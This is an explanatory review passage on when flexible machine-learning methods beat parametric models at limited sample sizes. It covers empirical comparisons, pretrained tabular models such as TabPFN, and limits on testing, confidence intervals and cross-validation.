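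Linear discriminant analysis did worse than naive Bayes on small samples and better on large ones, so there is a crossover within the generative family as well. This is because linear discriminant analysis has more parameters to estimate. On one data set, with 60 measurements for each of 208 sonar signals, naive Bayes estimates 60 variances, while linear discriminant analysis estimates 1,830 variances and covariances.

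There may be no crossover at any sample size. In 1975, Bradley Efron compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, assuming that the measurements are normal within each group. Under that assumption, both methods approach the same limit, but logistic regression needs between one and a half and two times as much data to get equally close, so it stays behind at every sample size. Xue and Titterington conclude that the choice between the methods depends on how much we trust each model's assumptions, and that no criterion for making that choice on real data is generally correct.

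### What happened with larger models

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, extended the theory from two labels to any fixed number, and to the logistic loss used in practice. They then applied naive Bayes and logistic regression to image recognition. A large network, already trained on other images, turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and one of the two methods classifies the photograph from that list.

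Zheng and colleagues tested seven networks on two collections of photographs. Naive Bayes approached its own limit faster in all 14 combinations, as the theory predicts, but it led on small samples and lost on large ones in only eight. A method that approaches its limit quickly can still lose on small samples if that limit is bad enough. The crossover appeared in all six combinations where the network had learned from labelled or captioned images, but in only two of the eight where it had learned from images alone. They conjecture that labelled training produces numbers that separate the categories more clearly, which would suit naive Bayes.

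For text, the size of the model seems to matter. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on nine text classification data sets. The training samples ranged from 128 texts to the full data. The discriminative networks predicted the label from the text, while the generative ones modelled the text and label together. For instance, a generative network could predict the text word by word given each possible label, then choose the label that made the text most probable.

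None of the single-layer networks did much better than guessing on small samples, so no method had an early lead, and only the discriminative one kept improving as the data grew. With 12 layers, two of the generative methods were ahead on small samples. Counting parameters would lead us to expect the opposite, since the larger networks have many more. Kasa and colleagues had a reason to look for an effect of size, because a generative network has to learn about the text as well as the label, and a very small one may not have the capacity for both.

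## Which does better on real data sets of limited size?

The crossover formula needs constants that nobody knows for a real problem, so researchers have compared the methods directly. Most of the well-known comparisons date from before 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest, because they leave out networks pretrained on artificial tables, and these networks have since changed the results for small samples. The older comparisons still show how the result depends on sample size, tuning and the measure of success.

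### Logistic regression against decision trees

In a 2000 study of 32 data sets by Tjen-Sien Lim and colleagues, logistic regression had an error rate 7 per cent lower than that of C4.5, the standard decision-tree program of the time. Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003), in *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, attributed this partly to small samples, since the average training set in that study had only 900 observations. They ran both methods on 36 real data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. For each data set, they started with about five observations per regression coefficient and increased the sample in steps, up to 1.2 million observations for the largest.

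In 15 of the 36 data sets, the better method changed as the sample grew. The trees overtook logistic regression in 11 of these, as we would expect of a more flexible method, but the reverse happened in the other four. In another 14 data sets, one method did better at every sample size, the trees in nine and logistic regression in five.

The amount of noise explained much of the difference. Perlich and colleagues measured it by the best AUC that any method reached. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen student who passed has a higher predicted chance of passing than a randomly chosen student who failed. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Three data sets were easy for every method. Of the rest, 20 had a best AUC of at least 0.85, and the trees were more accurate on 18 of them at the largest sample size. Among ten noisier data sets,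 logistic regression was more accurate on six and the trees on two. With noisy data, a tree's search for good cuts often finds patterns that are due to chance.

Perlich and colleagues also worked out how far a biased choice of sample sizes could change the overall result on the same 36 data sets. With sizes that suit the trees, the trees win on 22, tie on 13 and lose on one. With sizes that suit logistic regression, the trees win on eight, tie on 14 and lose on 14.

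The comparison was reasonably fair. Both methods used default settings, and changing C4.5's main setting on one large, noisy data set did not alter the conclusions. The scoring slightly favored the trees, because a win by either a single tree or an average of many trees counted for them. The regression also had no curved terms or interactions, which a statistician with 100,000 observations would normally try.

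### Events per variable in clinical data

Medical researchers often judge a sample by its events per variable, the number of patients who had the outcome divided by the number of candidate predictors. If 80 of a teacher's 400 students fail and the teacher considers eight measurements as predictors of failure, there are ten events per variable. Ten is a common minimum for logistic regression.

Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, asked how many events more flexible methods need. They took three groups of 1,282, 1,731 and 3,181 patients and copied each patient between 6 and 20 times to make larger artificial populations. They then fitted five methods to each population, including logistic regression, a neural network and a random forest. They treated each fitted model in turn as the truth and used its probabilities to generate new outcomes.

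Van der Ploeg and colleagues counted a method as having enough data once its AUC on its own training sample was less than 0.01 above its AUC on other patients. Logistic regression typically needed 20 to 50 events per variable. The random forest usually did not meet this criterion even with more than 200. They concluded that modern methods may need over ten times as many events per variable as logistic regression, and that medical researchers should use them only with very large data sets.

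That conclusion depends heavily on the criterion. A random forest with fully grown trees almost always fits its own training sample nearly perfectly. Suppose its AUC is 1.00 on the training sample and 0.80 on new patients, while logistic regression has an AUC of 0.81 on the training sample and 0.80 on new patients. Only the regression comes close to meeting the criterion, but the two methods rank new patients equally well. The criterion measures how much the training AUC overstates performance on new patients, which matters little to someone who tests the model on other patients.

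The results also depended on which model generated the outcomes. With the largest training sample of brain injury patients, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.806 and the forest 0.744 when a logistic regression generated the outcomes. When a forest generated them, the fitted forest had an AUC of 0.988 and the regression 0.817. A likely reason for the 0.988 is that the forest that generated the outcomes had overfitted the copied patients. Most patients in the validation half also had copies in the training half, so another forest could predict their outcomes from those copies.

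Events per variable is a rough guide to the sample size needed, even for regression. *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models* (2016) fitted models with 3 to 12 predictors to samples with 2 to 50 events per variable, and concluded that the number of events per variable does not by itself determine whether a sample is large enough.

A 2019 systematic review by Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues covered 71 clinical studies and 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning. The median study had 1,250 patients and eight events per candidate predictor. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. Machine learning did better on average only in the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, for example from faulty validation, where its advantage would raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81.

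The review pools single decision trees, which usually predict poorly, with forests and neural networks, so an average difference of zero doesn't mean that every method tied with regression. It also compares only how well the methods rank cases by risk. About four in five of the studies did not check whether the predicted risks were correct.

### Short time series, one at a time and together

Spyros Makridakis, Evangelos Spiliotis and Vassilios Assimakopoulos reported a similar result for forecasting in 2018. They took 1,045 monthly series, mostly economic or business data, from an earlier competition and held back the last 18 months of each to test the forecasts, which left 63 to 108 months for fitting. The eight statistical methods included exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a weighted average of past values and has only a few parameters. As a group, they were more accurate than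 the machine-learning methods on both measures of error and at every forecasting distance.

We would expect this from the crossover argument, given so few observations. But the researchers trained each neural network on a single series. A company forecasting a thousand products can train one model on all of them, and the 1,045 series together contain more than 65,000 months of data. Many series share patterns, such as a December peak or a slow recovery after a fall, although the months are not all independent observations.

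The winners of two later competitions both trained models across many series. In the M4 competition of 2018, entrants forecast 100,000 series. The six entries that used only machine learning all did worse than a simple average of three statistical forecasts. The winner, Slawek Smyl, combined exponential smoothing for each series with a neural network trained across many series, and was almost 10 per cent more accurate than that average. The M5 competition of 2020 used 42,840 related series of Walmart sales. The winning entry used boosting, which adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. Its error was about 22 per cent lower than that of the best statistical benchmark.

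In 2023, Makridakis and colleagues returned to the original competition data, this time with neural networks trained across series. Combinations of these networks did better than most of the statistical methods, especially for monthly series and longer forecasts, although they took far more computing time. The individual series were the same length as before. The 2018 result was correct for a forecaster who has only one series, but it did not apply to one who has many related series.

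### A four-variable benchmark for children's lives

In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results were published in 2020, Matthew Salganik and colleagues asked researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. Flexible methods had 12,942 variables to work with, collected from 4,242 American families between a child's birth and age nine. Researchers could train their models on half the families, but because of missing answers, each outcome was known for fewer than 1,500 of them.

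The organisers compared valid predictions from 160 teams with those of a regression on four variables chosen by experts: the mother's race or ethnicity, her education, her marital status at the birth, and an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it. The best submissions were only slightly better than this benchmark. They explained about 20 per cent of the variation in material hardship and grades, and about 5 per cent in the other four outcomes. Their typical error was about a tenth smaller than that from predicting the average for everyone in the first two outcomes, and about a fortieth smaller in the other four.

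The tuning and the test were unusually fair, because teams could use any method they liked and the organisers scored everyone on families whose outcomes no team had seen. Picking the best of 160 entries on those families makes the winner look slightly better than it is, so its true advantage over the benchmark may be even smaller. But many teams also used some form of regression, so the challenge was not a clean comparison of parametric with non-parametric methods. The benchmark also had the advantage of expert knowledge. With nine times as many variables as training families, finding the useful ones from the data alone is itself hard.

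The results don't show whether a larger sample would have helped. The Bayes risk may be high, because a car accident or a helpful neighbour can change a child's life without appearing in any survey. The estimation error may also be high, because 1,500 families are few for so many variables. In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be hard to predict even with large data sets and complex methods.

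### Estimating one average effect

Flexible methods did better in a comparison where the goal was to estimate a single number. Rudolph, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *All models are wrong, but which are useful*, compared methods for estimating the average effect of a treatment, such as how much tutoring raises the pass rate. Students who choose tutoring differ from those who don't, so an estimate has to adjust for those differences.

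Rudolph and colleagues drew their simulated populations at random to avoid picking examples that favoured a particular method. They planned 3,000 populations, each with a yes-or-no treatment, a yes-or-no outcome and six background variables, and took repeated samples of 100, 500 and 1,000 from each. The two parametric methods were a logistic regression without interactions and a method that reweighted the treated and untreated groups to make them comparable. The two main non-parametric methods were an average of many Bayesian regression trees and targeted estimation, which used an ensemble of learning methods.

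One or both of the non-parametric methods had the smallest mean squared error in every setting, even with 100 observations. With 1,000 observations, the parametric methods had a bias of more than 10 percentage points in 11 and 13 per cent of the most complex populations, while the non-parametric methods had a bias that large in none of them.

The table gives the percentage of 95 per cent confidence intervals that contained the true effect, in a typical population where the treatment effect was the same for everyone.

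| Population | n | Logistic regression | Bayesian trees | Targeted estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interactions | 100 | 93 | 100 | 82 |
| No interactions | 1,000 | 95 | 98 | 93 |
| Up to three-way interactions | 100 | 89 | 99 | 76 |
| Up to three-way interactions | 500 | 74 | 98 | 87 |
| Up to three-way interactions | 1,000 | 55 | 98 | 89 |

When there were interactions, more data made the regression's intervals less reliable, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. At 100 observations, the intervals from targeted estimation were too narrow and those from the Bayesian trees were too wide. The intervals from targeted estimation improved when Rudolph and colleagues fitted its models on one part of the sample and applied them to another.

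Flexible methods have an advantage here that they lack when predicting individual outcomes. Targeted estimation predicts both the outcome and each student's chance of receiving the treatment, and its bias depends on the product of the two prediction errors. If both errors shrink at the slow rate of n^(−1/4), their product shrinks at the usual parametric rate of 1/√n.

The comparison was less fair in its choice of regression, which had no interactions even in populations built from them. An analyst with 1,000 observations could have included some. The ensemble had a regression of the same kind among its candidates. The comparison also used very few background variables, only six. About a fifth of the planned samples are missing because the program could not construct some of the populations.

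### Learning from artificial tables

Until recently, a flexible method usually had to learn everything about a small table from that table alone. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) changed this in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* by training a network, TabPFN, on about 100 million artificial tables before giving it any real one.

Bayesian statistics explains why this can help. Suppose a teacher thinks two descriptions of the students are equally likely. In the first, each student has a 60 per cent chance of passing, regardless of study. In the second, the chance is 90 per cent for students who study more than five hours and 10 per cent for the rest. The teacher has observed only three students, who studied 8, 10 and 12 hours and all passed. The probability of this is 0.6³ = 0.216 under the first description and 0.9³ = 0.729 under the second, so the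 probability of the second description rises to 0.729/(0.216 + 0.729), or 77 per cent. The teacher then weights each description's prediction by its new probability, which gives a new student who studies two hours a 21 per cent chance of passing.

A nearest-neighbour method would predict a pass, because it uses only the data on the three students. The teacher can do better by also using a prior, which is the set of descriptions they consider possible and the probability they give each one before seeing any data. The teacher's prediction is good only if the prior is reasonable.

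TabPFN's prior is a computer program that generates artificial tables. The program draws a random network of causes and effects, then passes random numbers through it using small neural networks, decision trees and other functions, with noise added at each step. It uses some of the resulting values as columns and one as the outcome. Some tables also have missing values or irrelevant columns. During training, TabPFN is given a table with some outcomes hidden, predicts them, and adjusts its weights to give the hidden outcomes a higher probability. The best possible predictions for these tables are the Bayesian ones, which average over every mechanism the program could have used, weighting each by how well it fits the visible data. TabPFN learns to approximate this average without calculating it.

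The network's weights stay fixed when a user supplies a real table. It takes the whole sample as input and returns predictions in a few seconds. None of its millions of weights has to be estimated from the user's four hundred students, so it avoids much of the error that flexibility usually adds in small samples. Its predictions can still follow a straight line, a step or a complicated curve, because the artificial tables it was trained on include all of these.

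Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real data sets with up to 10,000 rows. They rescaled the AUC on each classification data set so that the best method scored 1 and the worst 0. TabPFN averaged 0.939, and CatBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, averaged 0.752. With up to four hours of tuning for each method, the averages rose to 0.952 and 0.822. TabPFN also matched CatBoost's default accuracy with half the training data.

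The competing methods had plenty of tuning time, but the rescaling makes small differences look large. If the methods' AUCs on a data set range from 0.80 to 0.85, a rescaled gap of 0.187 is less than 0.01 in actual AUC. The developers also ran the tests themselves and included only data sets within their model's size limits.

### Is a pretrained network consistent?

*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) examined the consistency of an earlier TabPFN, which was trained on artificial tables of up to 1,023 rows. Users had noticed that it kept improving on larger tables, although it had not been trained on any.

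Exact Bayesian prediction would explain the improvement, because under suitable conditions it converges to the best approximation of the truth that the prior allows. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) gives a similar result, provided that the posterior concentrates on a single distribution as data accumulate. But TabPFN only approximates Bayesian prediction, and Nagler points out that there is no reason for the approximation to hold at sample sizes it was not trained on.

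Nagler therefore treats the finished network as a fixed rule and splits its error into variance and bias. The variance goes to zero if changing one observation has less and less effect on the prediction as n grows. Nagler proves that this condition holds for a one-layer transformer, whatever its weights. The bias is harder to remove. If it goes to zero for a rich enough set of distributions, the prediction for a student must in the limit depend only on the outcomes of very similar past students.

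A transformer gives each past observation a similarity score s and a weight proportional to eˢ. Suppose the 10 per cent of students most like the new one have a score of 2 and the rest have −2. The similar students then receive 86 per cent of the weight and the others 14 per cent, whether the sample contains a hundred students or a million. This fails Stone's first condition for local averages, which requires the weight on distant observations to go to zero as the sample grows. A network can process the weighted information further, so its remaining bias may be small, but Nagler concludes that we should not expect it to vanish.

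Simulation results were consistent with this. Nagler gave TabPFN samples with five variables that had a wavy relationship to the outcome. The variance fell like 1/n, and the squared bias fell until about 1,000 observations and then levelled off. As a simple remedy, Nagler also tried giving TabPFN only the nearest neighbours of each new point. With five variables and 10,000 observations, this version uses 60 observations for each new point. Its bias kept falling beyond 1,000 observations, but its variance was slightly larger.

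The theorem covers one-layer networks. Nagler expects deeper ones to behave similarly but doesn't prove it. The simulation used an earlier version of TabPFN. Current versions accept up to a million rows, so their bias may level off only at much larger sample sizes.

A network trained on artificial tables can also be unreliable near one particular truth, even if it does very well on tables typical of its prior, according to *SelectPFN* (2026). If only one artificial table in a billion resembles the teacher's data, bad predictions for such tables hardly affect the training score. Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) show in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* that when existing networks estimate treatment effects, the prior's influence may persist however much data the user supplies, which makes the estimate inconsistent. They propose a correction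 after the prediction that helps restore consistency.

As with the straight line in the previous section, some permanent bias is not a strong argument against using TabPFN on a few hundred observations.

### Where pretrained models stood in late 2026

*TabArena* (2025) compared 16 models on 51 data sets, chosen from 1,053 candidates. Pretrained models for small data matched or beat boosted trees. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced a broader benchmark, BeyondArena, with 142 data sets and 11 models, including linear and logistic regression. Pretrained models led on data sets with 100 to 10,000 training rows and on those where the test rows were drawn at random from the same table as the training rows.

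They did worse than conventional trees and neural networks on large tables and on grouped data, where the test rows come from a group absent from the training data. For example, a teacher might use one school's records to predict results at another. The new students are not drawn from the same distribution as the old ones, so the consistency theorems don't apply.

Newer models have narrowed these gaps. Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that the model ranks first overall on BeyondArena. Tuned conventional neural networks still lead on grouped data, large tables and predictions about later periods, but TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them below 100,000 rows. Other pretrained models are close competitors. In November, *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reported that its own model, Seldon, came second among 42 entries on BeyondArena's 103 randomly split data sets, behind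 another pretrained model called Kumo-Tabular.

These rankings use Elo ratings, as in chess, which are calculated from how often one method beats another. Seldon's rating of 1518, against 1000 for the boosted-tree program XGBoost with default settings, corresponds to winning about 95 per cent of comparisons. The rating doesn't reflect the size of the wins, so a model that was better by a thousandth on every data set would have an excellent rating, though a teacher would never notice the difference. Prior Labs also helped create BeyondArena, so independent tests are especially useful.

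*Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compares TabPFN 2.5 with 12 established methods on 12 clinical tasks with between 788 and 139,528 patients. The best established method beat TabPFN on ten tasks, but mostly by less than 0.02 in AUC. That method was a form of boosting on 11 tasks and a random forest on the other, so logistic regression never came first. The comparison favoured the established methods, because Shaktah and colleagues chose the best of them for each task after seeing the results, whereas a user would have to choose in advance. Several of the data sets were also much larger than the ones for which TabPFN is most useful.

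The results in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (October 2026) fit the same pattern. In its comparison on eight clinical data sets, the model TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher than two boosted-tree programs on the diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer data, but about 0.03 lower than the better of the two on data from two large intensive-care databases.

*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with a parametric model. Ebrahim simulated patients, so each patient's true risk was known, and registered the analysis in advance. The samples had 200 to 3,000 patients, and the outcome affected 3, 10 or 30 per cent of them. The parametric model was a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps it stable when few patients have the outcome. Ebrahim measured calibration, meaning whether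 patients with a predicted risk of, say, 20 per cent have that risk on average.

TabPFN-3.5 was as well calibrated as the regression in 44 of 48 main scenarios and better calibrated in the other four. Those four each had 200 patients and a 3 per cent risk, so about six patients had the outcome. The regression's predictions were much too extreme in these tiny samples, although advocates of simple models would expect it to be at its best there. Another pretrained model, TabICLv2, was also better calibrated than the regression in those four scenarios, but worse in four with 3,000 patients. Pretrained models compared more favourably with the regression in 1,000 randomly drawn designs, where their calibration was clearly better in 25 to 38 per cent of designs, depending on the model, and clearly worse in none.

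Ebrahim's margins for calling two methods equivalent were so wide that in 12 of the 48 scenarios, a model that gave every patient's true risk counted as only equivalent to the regression. Calibration is also only part of accuracy. A model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

Ebrahim also tested a generalised additive model, which has no pretraining and fits a smooth curve for each continuous variable from the patient data alone. With 200 patients, it had the worst calibration of the methods compared. Its predicted risks were off by 4.3 to 5.3 percentage points on average, compared with 1.8 to 4.0 for the regression. The pretrained flexible methods did at least as well as the regression at that sample size.

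## Can the data show whether the sample is large enough?

The data can show this only partly. A teacher can test a fitted predictor on students whose data were not used to fit it, and the measured error rate has a known margin of error at every sample size and under every distribution. If the error rate is low enough for the teacher's purpose, the sample was large enough. If it is 32 per cent and the teacher needs a lower rate, whether more students would help depends on how far 32 per cent is above the Bayes risk, and no one can estimate the Bayes risk from a sample with any useful guarantee.

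### Counting mistakes on held-out students

Suppose the teacher sets m past students aside, fits a predictor to the others and counts its mistakes on the m. The predictor does not change after fitting, so each held-out student is an independent trial with the same probability of a mistake. Devroye and colleagues use an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 to show that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2mε²).

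With 1,000 held-out students, the measured rate is within 4.3 percentage points of the true one in at least 95 per cent of samples. The formula involves only m and ε, so the margin is the same for a single cut-off as for a network with a billion weights, and it does not depend on how many measurements each student has.

A teacher with 400 students can hold out fewer. Holding out 100 gives a margin of 13.6 points and leaves only 300 for fitting. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin than necessary, but an exact calculation doesn't help much. If the predictor makes 31 mistakes in 100, the exact 95 per cent interval for its error rate runs from about 22 to 41 per cent. In the course from the first section, predicting that everyone passes has an error rate of 40.2 per cent, which is inside that interval, so this test can't rule out that the predictor is no better than predicting that everyone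 passes.

The held-out students must also play no part in choosing the predictor. If the teacher tries 100 predictors on them and keeps the best, the winner's score probably partly reflects luck. Multiplying Hoeffding's bound by the number of candidates gives a margin that holds for all of them at once, including the winner. The table shows these margins in percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence.

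| Held-out students | 1 candidate | 100 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 | 20.4 | 25.4 |
| 400 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 12.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Whenever the margin holds, the winner's true error rate exceeds the best candidate's by at most twice the margin. If all the candidates have high error rates, so does the winner.

### One predictor or the method behind it?

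A held-out test measures how well one fitted predictor performs. The claim that random forests work well with 300 students is about a method, so it depends on how the method would perform with other samples of 300. Luo and Barber (2024) prove in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* that such a claim is much harder to support than one about a single fitted predictor.

They study tests that can run the method any number of times, on real or invented data, but don't use any knowledge of how it works inside. Suppose passes and fails are equally common, and the method predicts perfectly after training on n students. We want to certify that it beats a coin toss, with at most a 5 per cent chance of certifying a method that doesn't. If we have N students, our chance of certifying the method is at most about 5 per cent times 2^(N/n). That is about 10 per cent when N is barely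 above n, and an 80 per cent chance requires at least about 4n students.

A method can have a fault that the sample doesn't trigger. For example, a method might work perfectly unless its training sample includes a student of some rare kind, in which case all its predictions are wrong. If half of all training samples of size n include such a student, the method's expected error is 50 per cent. But a sample of N students includes no such student with probability 2^(−N/n), and the method then appears perfect. A test that certified perfect methods more often than the limit allows would also certify this method too often.

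A simple test comes close to the limit. We can divide 400 students into five batches of 80, train the method separately on 79 students from each batch, and predict the outcome for the remaining student. A method no better than a coin toss gets all five predictions right at most about 3 per cent of the time. But five correct predictions would only show that the method works when trained on 79 students, and the teacher wanted to know whether it works with 400.

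Faults like this are contrived, and we can rule them out for a simple method such as nearest neighbours by examining how it works, but we usually can't do this for a large network. Luo and Barber also consider the case where the method is assumed to be stable, meaning that removing one training observation changes its errors only slightly. This assumption doesn't help unless the method is so stable that different samples produce predictors with nearly the same error rate.

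### Two courses that produce the same sample

Even if the teacher knew the predictor's error rate exactly, they still wouldn't know the Bayes risk. Devroye and colleagues prove that for every sample size and every method of estimating the Bayes risk, there is a distribution for which the estimate is wrong by nearly 0.25 on average.

The proof compares two courses. In both, each student has one of K equally likely records. In the first course, a coin toss decides each student's outcome, so the Bayes risk is one half. In the second, each record has a fixed outcome, which a coin toss determined before the course began, so the Bayes risk is zero.

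The teacher can tell the two courses apart only if two students in the sample have the same record. Those students would always have the same outcome in the second course, but only half the time in the first. With 400 students and ten million possible records, more than 99 per cent of samples contain no such pair, and in those samples the teacher has to give the same estimate for both courses. An estimate of 0.1, for example, is wrong by 0.4 for the first course and by 0.1 for the second. Whatever the estimate, the two errors add up to at least 0.5, so their average is at least 0.25.

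With two possible outcomes, the Bayes risk is always between 0 and 0.5. A teacher who ignores the data and answers 0.25 is therefore never wrong by more than 0.25, and no estimate has a smaller worst-case error.

Plotting the error against the sample size doesn't help either. In both courses, a predictor trained on 100, 200 or 400 students is wrong about half the time. More data will never reduce the error in the first course, while in the second, memorising the records would bring it below 1 per cent, but only after about 39 million students. So the curve can be flat because the error has reached the Bayes risk, or because the sample is still far too small.

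The teacher can at least get an upper limit on the Bayes risk, because it is never higher than the error rate of any actual predictor. If a predictor is wrong about 3 per cent of 1,000 held-out students, the teacher can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 7 per cent, so no other method could lower it by more than 7 points. There is no comparable lower limit to show that an error rate of 32 per cent is the lowest possible.

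People often estimate the Bayes risk with the error rate of a consistent method. Devroye and colleagues point out that this estimate can converge arbitrarily slowly. It is also useless for judging the method that produced it, because that would compare the method with itself.

### A known range rescues the mean

The same kind of argument rules out guarantees for a quantity as simple as the mean. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that, whatever the sample size, no confidence interval of finite length is guaranteed to contain the mean 95 per cent of the time under every distribution. As with the insurer's rare accidents, a value too rare to appear in most samples can still move the mean any distance. An interval that allows for such values has to extend arbitrarily far, even when the sample looks ordinary.

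If the outcomes have known limits, as exam marks do, this can't happen. For such outcomes, Romano and Wolf's *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (2000) constructs an interval whose coverage holds at every sample size and under every distribution within the limits. In large samples, it is as short as the usual interval based on the normal distribution.

The usual interval has no such guarantee, even when the scores have known limits. Suppose one student in 40,000 scores 1 and the rest score 0. Nearly every sample of 400 then consists entirely of zeros, so the usual interval shrinks to the single point 0, although the true mean is 1/40,000. The bootstrap, which estimates precision by resampling the data, fails in the same way.

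### How precise is a fitted curve?

A teacher who fits a curve of average marks would like to draw a margin of error around it that is narrow if the true curve is smooth and wide if it is rough. The margin of error generally can't adapt in this way, although some estimates of the curve itself can, coming close to the best possible rate of convergence however smooth the curve is.

Suppose a confidence interval for the height of a density at one point must have 95 per cent coverage for every density whose kth derivative stays within a fixed limit. Low (1997) proved in *On nonparametric confidence intervals* that its average length is then at least proportional to n^(−k/(2k+1)), even if the true density is much smoother than this condition requires. Genovese and Wasserman extended the result to regression in *Adaptive Confidence Bands*. An interval whose length doesn't depend on the data does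 equally well, apart from a constant, so the data determine where to put the interval but not how long to make it. With k = 1 and a million observations, the length is about 0.01, ignoring constants, compared with about 0.001 for a correct parametric model.

A smooth curve and the same curve with a small enough bump, like the ones behind Stone's rate, produce practically the same samples, so an interval has to be long enough to cover both. The teacher can shorten it by assuming that there are no bumps, but can't confirm this from the data. Genovese and Wasserman conclude that the widths of such intervals are "essentially arbitrary" in practice, because they depend on smoothness assumptions that people hold loosely and can't easily check.

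Low found an exception for some assumptions about shape, such as that the density never rises. Otherwise, according to *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (2011), we must exclude some functions altogether to get margins that adapt to a range of smoothness. Genovese and Wasserman instead guarantee only that their band covers either the true curve or a simpler version without its isolated spikes. They start with a simple model, move to a more complex one only if a test rejects the fit, and draw the band around the result. Many people already work this way, though usually without saying that the band may miss the spikes.

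### Hiding one variable in the digits of another

Suppose the teacher wants to know whether hours of tutoring are related to exam marks among students with the same prior ability. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) prove that no useful test can guarantee a limit on false alarms if ability is a continuous measurement. If a test raises a false alarm in at most 5 per cent of samples whenever there is no relationship, it also detects a real relationship in at most 5 per cent of samples, however strong the relationship and however large the sample. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and reporting a relationship at random 5 per cent of the time.

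The proof works by hiding the tutoring hours in the ability score. For a student with a score of 63.27 and 14 hours of tutoring, we can change the score to 63.270000014. The change is too small to matter to any ordinary test, but the score now determines the hours exactly. Students with identical scores all had the same amount of tutoring, so among them tutoring can't be related to marks. Every distribution with a real relationship therefore has a near-copy without one. A test that examined the ninth decimal place could detect this copy, but it would miss a copy with the hours hidden in later decimal places.

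If ability had only two levels, the teacher could test for a relationship within each level. For continuous measurements, Shah and Peters propose using any regression method to predict tutoring and marks separately from ability, then testing whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. The false-alarm rate approaches the intended rate if the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. At Stone's rate, a smoothness of 1 is enough when ability is a single score. If the teacher must also adjust for nine other variables and the two curves are equally smooth, both need a smoothness above 5. The test also misses relationships that leave the prediction errors uncorrelated.

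### Choosing between a line and a flexible curve

The teacher can choose between two methods without knowing the Bayes risk, usually by cross-validation. The teacher can split the 400 students into ten groups of 40 and fit each method ten times, each time leaving out a different group and predicting its outcomes. Each method then has one prediction for every student, from a model fitted without that student's data, and the teacher keeps the method with the smaller average error.

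Cross-validation uses every student for both fitting and testing, but any two of the ten models share most of their data. The prediction errors are therefore not independent, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) cites a 2004 proof by Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet that no estimator of cross-validation's variance is unbiased for every distribution. O'Connell and Speiser divide the variance into a part due to the random grouping and a part due to the sample. The first part is small here because every student is tested equally often. Repeating the procedure with new groups can reduce that part further, but it doesn't reduce the part due to the sample.

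We can estimate how often the teacher would pick the worse method. Suppose a straight-line classifier has an error rate of 30 per cent, a flexible one has 32 per cent, and exactly one of them is wrong for 20 per cent of students. If we ignore the extra noise from refitting, the teacher picks the worse one about 33 per cent of the time with 100 students and 19 per cent of the time with 400. It takes about 1,350 students to bring this down to 5 per cent. But the wrong choice raises the error rate by only two percentage points here. If the difference were ten points, the teacher would choose correctly about 99 per cent of the time with 100 students. Cross-validation on a small sample is therefore a reasonable way to avoid a bad method, but a narrow win is weak evidence that the winner is better.

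A confidence interval for the difference can be unreliable, even in large samples. In *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025) study the Lasso, a form of linear regression that shrinks coefficients and sets some of them to zero. In their simulations, the standard cross-validation interval for the error of one Lasso fit contains the true error about as often as it should, but the interval for the difference in error between two fits with slightly different penalties contains the true difference much too rarely.

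This happens because the two fits make nearly the same predictions. The difference between their errors is tiny, so changes from refitting that hardly affect the error of a single fit are large relative to that difference. More data doesn't solve the problem, because the two fits become more alike as the sample grows. Bayle and colleagues prove the instability when the true relationship is linear and the noise is normal, which should be an easy case. The same problem may arise with a correct parametric model and a consistent flexible method, since their predictions also converge.

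Some statisticians test the parametric model directly. The lecture notes *Testing Parametric Regression Models with Nonparametric Smoothers* (2011) fit a straight line and a smooth curve to 300 points from a slightly curved relationship. The smooth curve's mean squared error on these points is 0.0045 lower than the line's. It would usually be lower even if the relationship were straight, because the curve is more flexible. The notes therefore simulate 200 data sets from the fitted line and fit both models to each. The curve never reduces the error by as much as 0.0045 in these simulations, so the line is almost certainly wrong, although it explains 85 per cent of the variation in the original data.

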